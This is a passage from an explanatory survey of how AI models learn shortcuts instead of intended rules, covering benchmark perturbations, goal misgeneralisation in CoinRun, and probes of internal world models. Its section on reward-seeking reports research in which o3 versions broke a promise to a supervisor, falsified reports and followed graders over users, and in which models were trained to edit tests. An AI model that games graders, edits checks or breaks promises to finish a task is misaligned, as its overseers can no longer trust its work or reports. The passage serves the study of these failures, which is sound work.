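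Yu and Zhou argue that the placeholders don't simply make questions harder. In five smaller models, the replacement had almost no effect on CLadder questions that already used made-up words, or on questions about observed probabilities with no intervention. But there was little accuracy to lose in either case, because guessing scores 50%. The models averaged 50.8% on the questions about observed probabilities before the replacement, and those that still gave varied answers on the made-up words also scored close to chance.

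A comparison between topics is more convincing. The same five models lost 21.3 points on CLadder's questions about vaccines and 12.1 on those about smoking, but gained 8.8 on those about water. This is consistent with the models relying partly on common beliefs, which is a shortcut because CLadder's answers should come from the figures.

The nine models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. About a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer, so these figures are rough. Yu and Zhou tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In *A2RBench* (May 2026), replacing familiar symbols in abstract reasoning tasks lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 17.7 points and that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro by only 4.6, although their overall scores were within two points of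 each other.

### Removing or changing a medical image

Some medical benchmarks ask for a diagnosis from an image and a short text. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (September 2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft took multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, and removed the images. Without them, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions.

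The text of a question may contain enough to make the diagnosis, so a high score without the image isn't necessarily a fault. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed need the image. Without it, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each scored 37.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer.

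So something other than the image helps models pick the right option. They may have seen the questions before or know which diagnoses are common. The wrong options also help. When the researchers replaced all four with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%.

The image raised GPT-5's score on the 175 questions from 37.7% to 66.3%, so these results do not show that GPT-5 ignores the image when it has one. The prompt also required models to reply only with an option, so guessing when the image was missing followed the instructions. A doctor would also guess on an exam with a missing picture, but should ask for the picture when treating a patient.

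The researchers also shuffled the answer options. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 37.7% to 32.0%, which they take as a sign that it relies on the position of the answers. With images, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, which they say may be chance. But the two changes are similar in size: the drop is 10 questions out of 175 and the rise is 8. If the two text-only runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, so the drop could easily be chance as well. Without images, OpenAI's o4-mini scored the same before and after shuffling.

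In their most direct test, Gu and colleagues kept the text of 40 questions and swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5% and o3 from 76.7% to 52.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret these drops as evidence that the models rely on learned pairings between images and answers. However, a model that had only memorised the answers to these questions would have kept giving the old ones and scored close to zero. GPT-5 chose the new correct option about half the time. Its errors could be old answers or misreadings of a harder image, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between the two.

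*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (June 2026), a later study, recorded changes of answer, which are easier to interpret. GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases after the researchers introduced a contradiction, while DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max kept all of theirs.

### Reversing the conditions

Many large buildings have monitoring systems that raise an alert when sensor readings meet certain conditions. A technician must then work out what is wrong. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) turned 118 expert-written rules for such alerts into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. One question describes a running pump whose pressure has been more than 4 psi away from its target for two hours. The correct answer is that the pressure sensors need calibration, repair or replacement.

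De Silva and colleagues tested whether models evaluate the conditions by reversing the comparison signs and adding the option "None of the above". After the reversal, the pump's pressure is within 4 psi of its target, so there is no fault to explain. The researchers treat "None of the above" as the only correct answer to every reversed question.

| Model | Old answer | "None of the above" | Another option |
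|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 63.4% | 20.7% | 15.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 50.2% | 15.5% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Small | 48.8% | 16.6% | 34.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy of 29 models on the ordinary questions, but of these three, it kept the old answer most often. When the researchers extended the test to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none chose "None of the above" more than 24% of the time.

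These figures are more informative than a drop in accuracy, because they include how often a model gave the answer that the shortcut predicts. They are also far too large to be noise, even though the benchmark is smaller than it looks. Its 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant fault or action come from 118 rules, about 44 per rule, and a model tends to get most questions from one rule right or most of them wrong. With a correlation of 0.896 between questions from the same rule, each one adds little new information. The effective number of independent questions is about

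5,180 / (1 + 43 × 0.896) ≈ 131.

For a sample of 131, the standard error of Claude's 63.4% is about 4 points.

"None of the above" may not always be the right answer to a reversed question. Another question describes a chiller that is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kW for three hours, and the correct answer is that an oil heater could be running. If the condition is reversed to less than 5 kW, an oil heater could still explain the power draw, so a model that keeps the old answer may have read the condition correctly. De Silva and colleagues checked the reversed questions by hand, but examples like this suggest that the 63.4% includes some defensible answers.

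Models may also tend to avoid "None of the above", especially when a question implies that a fault exists by asking for its cause. Adding the option to the ordinary, unreversed questions would measure this. Giving the reversed questions to technicians would also help, since nine practitioners averaged only 45.0% on the ordinary ones.

DiagnosticIQ also includes a placeholder test, which had a much smaller effect than Caliper's. De Silva and colleagues replaced only words that appeared in the conditions and in exactly one answer option, since these could give the answer away. Four leading models lost 2.1 points on average, so they don't seem to depend much on matching words, the kind of shortcut that HANS exposed in BERT. Unlike replacing every noun in a CRASS question, this test doesn't remove most of the information a solver needs.

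### When newer models no longer fail

In 2024, o1-mini subtracted the small kiwis from the total, although their size didn't affect the count. In the August 2026 test, irrelevant sentences barely reduced the accuracy of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025. These models may have learned the intended rule, which is to use only the quantities that bear on the question. Alternatively, their developers may have trained them on the public GSM-Symbolic questions or similar ones, which would teach a model to ignore this kind of distraction without making it better at judging relevance elsewhere.

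Golsefid's irrelevant sentences were newly written, so the models can't have passed by recalling published answers, but they could still have trained on many problems of the same type. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (January 2026), additional training on the logical relationships in problems raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM-Symbolic from 52.9% to 79.6%, while training on ordinary worked solutions raised it to 70.7%. The paper attributes the larger gain to better understanding, but gap-filling would also raise the score on a known test.

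The failures on impossible premises don't show whether a model has learned to ignore irrelevant information in general. Noticing that a problem makes no sense is a different skill, and a model could have learned one without the other. A better test would require the same skill in a different setting, for example by putting irrelevant entries in a train timetable or irrelevant clauses in a contract. A model that had learned only to ignore odd remarks in school arithmetic should do worse there than on the kiwi problem.

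Both explanations can be true. In the SCAN and grammar experiments, more varied training examples made networks more likely to learn a general rule. A developer who fills a gap with a thousand copies of the kiwi problem will probably get a model that is good at kiwi problems, but training on a wide range of distractions may teach it to judge relevance. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, found that large language models could follow written descriptions of invented languages without any examples, so they can apply some rules that run against familiar patterns. Outsiders without access to the training data can't tell how varied a developer's examples were, so they have to test settings that those examples are unlikely to have covered.

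## Agents that earn high reward while pursuing a different goal

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the learner, usually called an agent, acts in a series of situations and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Nobody shows it the right answer. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more common. The agent learns a rule, called a policy, that maps what it observes to what it does.

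Designers choose a reward to represent a goal, but the reward can only distinguish between goals that lead to different actions during training. Suppose an agent earns points for reaching a coin, and the coin always lies against the right-hand wall. Heading for the coin and heading for the wall produce the same actions in every training situation, so the reward doesn't favor either policy, however long training runs.

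### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a video game called CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left of each level, and the only coin is at the far right. Hitting an obstacle or reaching 1,000 steps ends the level. A program generates the levels, so new ones are always available for a held-out test, but the coin is at the far right in those too.

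In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. It generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, as did agents trained with other random seeds.

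They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Outside its training distribution, the agent still acts competently, but it earns little reward because it appears to be optimising something else. The fault doesn't lie in the reward, since the designers wanted the coin and rewarded only the coin. (With a badly chosen reward, an agent would score well while doing something nobody wanted.)

An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin slightly less often than it would have missed an invisible one, which means it may not have ignored the coin completely. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), found a small advantage of 3.63% for its own standard agent and suggests that avoiding monsters and lava could explain it.

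### Moving the coin in a few training levels

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. Placing it randomly in more levels helped further.

An agent that always ran right on that 2% mixture would lose at most 2% of the available reward, which is easy to overlook in an average score. But training lasted 200 million steps, with at most 1,000 steps per attempt, so the agent made at least 200,000 attempts, and the coin was randomly placed in about 4,000 or more of them. The networks that learned to count a's and b's had almost no such examples to correct them.

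An agent can learn to pursue the coin without seeing every test position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level. The resulting agent pursued coins anywhere in the level.

Varied training helped less in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large, even though location was no longer a reliable guide to the cheese.

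### Why this is a failure of goal and not of skill

An agent scores zero whether it falls into lava or runs past the coin. Langosco and colleagues counted these outcomes separately, classifying dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability and reaching the end without the coin as a failure of goal.

They also give a formal criterion. Take a record τ of everything an agent did in a test, and compare two explanations of it. On one, the agent was pursuing some reward function R. On the other, it was a *device*, which follows a fixed set of responses d. Each explanation gives the record a probability:

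p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the weight that each possible reward or device has before anyone looks at the record. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if its test reward is low and p_agent is larger on average than p_device.

Langosco and colleagues tested this criterion on artificial paths through a 20 × 20 grid. For paths leading straight to where the goal used to be, −log p was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, making the agent explanation roughly eight million times more probable. For mostly random paths, the figures were 72 and 69, and the criterion gave a 7% probability of an agent.

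Researchers can know that an agent has the wrong goal without knowing which goal it has. The CoinRun agent could have been trying to move right or to reach the end wall. Its network had two parts, an actor that chose the actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic, whose estimates typically peaked just before the wall, had learned to associate the wall with reward.

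In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This counts as a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training reward was consistent with both goals.

### Models that follow their grader

Language models now get much of their training through RL, in which an automated *grader* scores their outputs, for example by running tests on their code. A model could learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. The second tendency, called *reward-seeking*, produces the same behaviour as the first whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

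The CoinRun remedy of adding training levels in which the coin is away from the wall may not work here. Every new training task also has a grader, and a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward will score well on that task too.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what the model believes without changing the tasks. Their longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the details.

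Describing the grader's wishes in the prompt is an unreliable test of a model's goal. When asked for a random odd number, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training answered 4 because stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. But when GPT-5.5 was given a conflict between a grader and a user, it recognised the test and sided with the user. Its choice could mean that it favours users, or that it worked out which answer the testers hoped to see.

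The researchers therefore put the beliefs in through further training:

1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the grader rewards one way of building a list in Python. It writes as many in which users prefer another way. The documents describe these preferences but never show a model acting on them.
2. One copy of the tested model trains on both sets. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
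3. Both copies write code for the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses the first style, f.

The result is a gap between two rates:

gap = rate(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − rate(users want f, grader wants the opposite)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows users has a gap of −1. (For averages over several tests, Højmark and colleagues use the difference in log-odds, because a rate that is already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move.)

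The team included the opposing preference because a model can generalize from a single belief to others. In early trials, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. They set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs, three style choices and two directions.

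Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, but they should have widened too if later versions had simply learned the documents better. The growth varied by test; it was clear on short Python problems, for instance, but mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

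Coding style is harmless, so the team ran a similar experiment on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Taught the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
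| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the belief that graders reward finishing didn't make it more dishonest. The belief that graders reward honesty did change its behaviour. Teaching it that the company's leadership wanted honesty had little effect when it was also taught that the grader wanted something else. In a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

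### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the test correctly identified the favoured authority each time. On three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training of that copy, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

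They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The documents might also have changed the models in ways other than instilling the intended beliefs. The team had to adjust the recipe repeatedly before it worked, so if another model shows no gap, it could still be reward-seeking and the recipe could be at fault.

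That warning applies to *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), which tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked on it. Either way, the o3 result can't yet be generalized to RL as a whole.

### Whether varied training helps

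In CoinRun, more varied training produced the intended behaviour. However, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, which sets out a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during RL, predicts that more varied training should also favour reward-seeking if the amount of computing is fixed. This is because such training favours strategies that work across many environments, and seeking reward is one of them.

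Suppose 10,000 training episodes are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A habit that suits only one kind can earn reward in about 1,000 episodes. If the episodes cover 1,000 kinds instead, that number falls to about 10. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes either way. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis that enough variety in tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

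This is consistent with the experiments on SCAN and grammar, in which varied examples made networks more likely to learn a general rule. "Do what the grader rewards" is also a general rule, and variety alone won't favour the intended rule over it.

The case for the prediction still seems to be mainly theoretical. Apollo Research reports checking the framework on several RL systems. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a related idea on small language models, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

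Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is a trait, w is the number of offspring and bars mark averages. A trait spreads if individuals that have it tend to leave more offspring, even if the trait isn't the cause. In the experiment, reward depended on the quality of an answer, and the trait merely tended to go with quality or against it. The trait became more common in the first case and rarer in the second, and the equation tracked the changes closely. That supports this way of analysing training but doesn't test the effect of variety. For that, researchers could train matched models on few and on many kinds of task, with equal computing, and compare their grader gaps.

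### A goal or a habit

"Goal" may overstate what the CoinRun agent learned. The rule "press right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce most of the agent's behaviour, including the walk through the wall. The formal criterion doesn't settle whether the agent has a goal. Langosco and colleagues applied it to artificial paths on a grid, not to the CoinRun agent, and their devices could respond only to the type of square in front of them. A device that could also detect its own position could store a move for every square and follow the same paths as an agent with a goal. The calculation also quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

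To test whether an agent has the goal of reaching the right-hand end of a level or just a habit of pressing right, one could build a level whose only route to the end starts with a long detour to the left, unlike anything in training. An agent with the goal should find the detour, while one with the habit should get stuck. The maze agent is a better candidate for having a goal, since each new maze needs its own route to the corner, although the agent had practised on a great many mazes. An agent in another game seems to have acted more from habit. It earned reward for opening chests with keys, and it sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys it already held, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

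The contrastive test gives stronger evidence that a model has learned more than a narrow habit. The models that Redwood trained to edit tests also changed their coding style to match a grader's newly described preferences, which learning to edit tests doesn't explain. But giving extra weight to anything about graders could also be a learned response, though a more abstract one. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary between kinds of task. Evidence of a goal would be stronger if a model learned that its usual tests no longer affected its reward, then targeted whatever did, using methods it had never practised.

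The contrastive test still wouldn't show why the model seeks the grader's approval. It might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid retraining that would change some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

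## Checking the rule by retraining or by looking inside

Højmark and colleagues retrained o3 to find out whose approval its behavior was geared toward, because they couldn't determine this from its ordinary coding answers. Other researchers retrain a model on a few examples of something new, then infer which rule it has learned from how it responds to cases the examples didn't cover. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model without retraining it.

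### The inductive bias probe

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* uses the example of a frog on a row of five lily pads. The frog starts on the first pad and at each turn jumps right, jumps left or stays put. A network receives only the list of moves and has to predict the next one. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave the frog on the second pad, so a network that tracks which pad the frog is on should treat them alike.

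Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call the pads and the rules for moving between them a *world model*, and each pad a *state*. To test whether a trained network relies on the states, they do the following:

1. Give each pad a random label, 0 or 1. Take 100 lists of moves and label each one according to the pad where it ends.
2. Train a copy of the network a little further on these 100 examples. This is called *fine-tuning*.
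3. Have the copy label new lists of moves.
4. Repeat with new random labels, until there are 100 copies.

They then compare the labels for pairs of lists, x and x′. If m_D is the copy trained on dataset D, the two measures are

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)), for pairs that end in the same state

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)), for pairs that end in different states

A copy that answers 1 to every input scores perfectly on R-IB but fails on D-IB, so both scores are needed. Both are rescaled so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. Individual answers aren't marked right or wrong, because a small dataset can be extended in several reasonable ways.

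When the outputs are continuous, they compare the network with an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same examples. The similarity of two inputs is then

−E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²],

the average squared difference between the outputs, with a minus sign. A network that extrapolates from the state should find the same pairs similar as the oracle does.

### Planets without gravity

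Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

A transformer with 109 million weights, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved. But it did badly on the inductive bias probe. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

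The team then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. Five random samples of test points produced five formulas:

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
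|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five don't contain the distance at all. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, and a formula search returns something even when the predictions follow no short formula. It would therefore be a mistake to treat them as five laws that the network uses. The erratic results still show that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law.

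The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network couldn't infer that mass from the orbit. The researchers partly compensated by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which made the masses irrelevant, but the predictions were still poor. A separate network trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses did no better, and its formula was m₁/e^r.

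### Lily pads and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tried five types of network on the lily pads and on the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces. After training, every type predicted a legal move 100% of the time on the pads and more than 99% of the time in Othello. The table shows probe scores for two of the types. The "Untrained" copies started from random weights and learned only from the 100 examples.

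| Network | Pads, R-IB | Pads, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training on lily pads clearly helped the LSTM. But in Othello, training lowered D-IB for all five types of network, so the trained networks were more likely than untrained ones to give two different boards the same label.

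The likely reason is that different boards can allow the same next moves, so a network can learn to predict moves without fully distinguishing those boards. For the trained transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, and the other four types showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often misplaced pieces in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

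The networks may still have learned something useful about the board. On the new task of saying which colour has more pieces, the transformer scored 95.6% when it had first been trained on Othello games, compared with 75.4% without that training.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores did better on new tasks like this one, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they omit the signs of the correlations. Recalculating the correlations for accuracy from the published scores gives the same sizes but negative signs, meaning that networks with a higher combined score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), were less accurate. One untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of this, so the correlations are poor evidence in either direction.

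### Does fine-tuning reveal the rule or change it?

The probe measures the inductive bias of a learner made up of the trained network and the fine-tuning procedure. Vafa and colleagues chose this definition because people use large models as starting points for new tasks. But a bad score may mean either that the network never learned the states or that it learned them and fine-tuning failed to use them.

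Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out a case simple enough to solve. Their network ends up giving each input feature i a weight β_i, and many sets of weights fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. In one limit, fine-tuning picks the fit with the smallest

Σ β_i² / |b_i|,

where b_i is the weight that the feature had after the original training. Features that the network already used are then cheap to use again. In another limit, it picks the fit with the smallest Σ β_i², which doesn't involve the original training at all. The scale of the starting weights determines which limit applies. A network in the second limit would do badly on the inductive bias probe whatever it had learned before. (Real networks are much more complicated, but changing the same scales also affected how well an image classifier learned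 new categories.)

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) describes a network that contains the right information but fails to build on it. Park trained transformers on seven geometry tasks about 5,075 real cities, each identified only by a number. One task was to give the distance between two cities, and another was to give the angle formed by three. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the internal representations of the cities formed a recognisable map of the world.

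Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on angles that involved the new cities, the network could use them in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Fine-tuning on distances together with another task worked worse than fine-tuning on the other task alone. A network that trained on the invented cities from the start placed them as accurately as the real ones, so their location wasn't the problem. Park suggests that fine-tuning on distances stores the new cities somewhere outside the map. The networks are small and Park calls the evidence correlational, but it's enough to show that failing a retraining test doesn't prove that the map is missing.

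Fine-tuning can also add something the model didn't have before. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), fine-tuning language models on a narrow topic shifts their internal activations by a roughly constant amount, even on unrelated text. Removing this shift from the fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B made it better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests the model had overfitted to the new topic.

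Probe scores also depend on the amount of new data. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformer on 500 examples instead of 10, R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. A probe score on its own is therefore weak evidence of what a network had learned beforehand. It is more informative to compare the score with that of an untrained network given the same fine-tuning, and in Othello the trained transformer still does worse.

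### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random list of starting numbers, which didn't indicate which bins were close together in space. Training only partly corrected this, and the network's internal representation of a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud. Without a reliable measure of distance, the network would struggle to calculate a force that depends on it.

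Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs, so that small errors didn't build up. They also varied how many earlier positions the network could use. Then they checked which quantities a simple weighted sum of its internal numbers could recover. (Researchers call such a readout a linear probe. It isn't a targeted probe, since it doesn't test the network's answers.)

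| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions seems to have fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, and it predicted orbits more accurately than the network given two. For a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, Kepler's and Newton's rules give the same answers, so a developer who only wants to predict such orbits has no reason to prefer Newton's.

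Limiting the network to two positions works partly because Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass. In the original data the sun's mass varied, so two positions would not have been enough to work out the next one. They also set out to explain why Vafa's network failed to use the force on a new task, but they found only that the force could be read out of their network.

### Information that a network has and doesn't use

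The leap-year network that learned "yes if 4 divides the year" receives all the digits of the year, so someone examining its early layers could probably read out whether the year is a century year. The network still gets 1900 wrong because that information has no effect on its answer.

In a larger example, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, trained transformers on directions for trips through Manhattan. The text for each trip gave a start and destination taken from real taxi rides, followed by directions such as "north, east, east". The team made three sets of trips: shortest routes, shortest routes after randomly lengthening or shortening streets, and random wandering.

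A readout usually recovered the current intersection, which could mean that the networks had learned a map. To test this, the researchers compared the continuations each network allowed after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. The street map allows the same continuations after both routes, so the network should too. The researchers also forced the networks off course by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones.

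| Training trips | Next turn is legal | Intersection can be read out | Same continuations allowed | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Altered shortest routes | 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The networks trained on shortest routes failed after a few detours. Even when a readout correctly identified a network's location, the network could still be unable to navigate from there.

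The third network is harder to judge. When the researchers drew the street map implied by its trips, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. True trips with the same rate of random errors gave a much better map, so random errors alone can't explain these flaws. Yet the network performed perfectly well when the researchers replaced a tenth of its turns, and it still completed 74% of trips when they replaced three quarters. The continuation test is also very strict. A pair of routes fails if the network gives every step of even one continuation a probability above 1% after the first route but not after the second, so a network can fail because of turns it would almost never take.

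To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can change the information and see whether the answer changes. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) does this with networks that solve Rubik's cubes. It overwrites the network's internal record of the cube with that of a different cube, then checks whether the next move suits the different cube. The move did so more often in networks that had been explicitly trained to represent the cube.

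Later training can make a model use information that it already contained but did not use. *Alignment tuning* turns a text predictor into an assistant, and cues such as a suggested answer can sway the tuned model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found a faint internal trace of this tendency in models before tuning, although it almost never affected their answers. Tuning made the trace three to five times stronger, and it then affected the answers.

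### Two hundred and seventy bracket networks

If a network's insides are going to replace test questions, they should predict what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on strings of brackets. Two rules fit their training data:

- *Counting*: answer "true" if there are as many closing brackets as opening ones.
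- *Nesting*: answer "true" if the counts are equal and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Both rules accept "(()())" and reject "(((". They differ on "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but closes a bracket that was never opened. The training data contained no strings of this kind.

The team trained 270 small transformers with different depths, widths, random seeds and strengths of *weight decay*, which discourages large weights. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18, all with a single layer, answered according to the first bracket. They can't have done this on ordinary strings, because the first bracket gives the wrong answer for half of the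 strings whose correct label is false. The rest fell in between, some close to one of the pure rules.

Using only ordinary strings, Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule in the networks' *attention heads*, the parts that determine how much information to take from each position in the string. In some heads, attention at the end of the string separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from positions where they didn't. The team counted a head if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

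Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most of the separating strings. Only 68% of the networks that mostly followed the nesting rule had such a head, so checking for one misses some cases. No single-layer network had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule.

The researchers also made predictions about networks they had set aside. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

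| Information used | Networks set aside at random | New combinations of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

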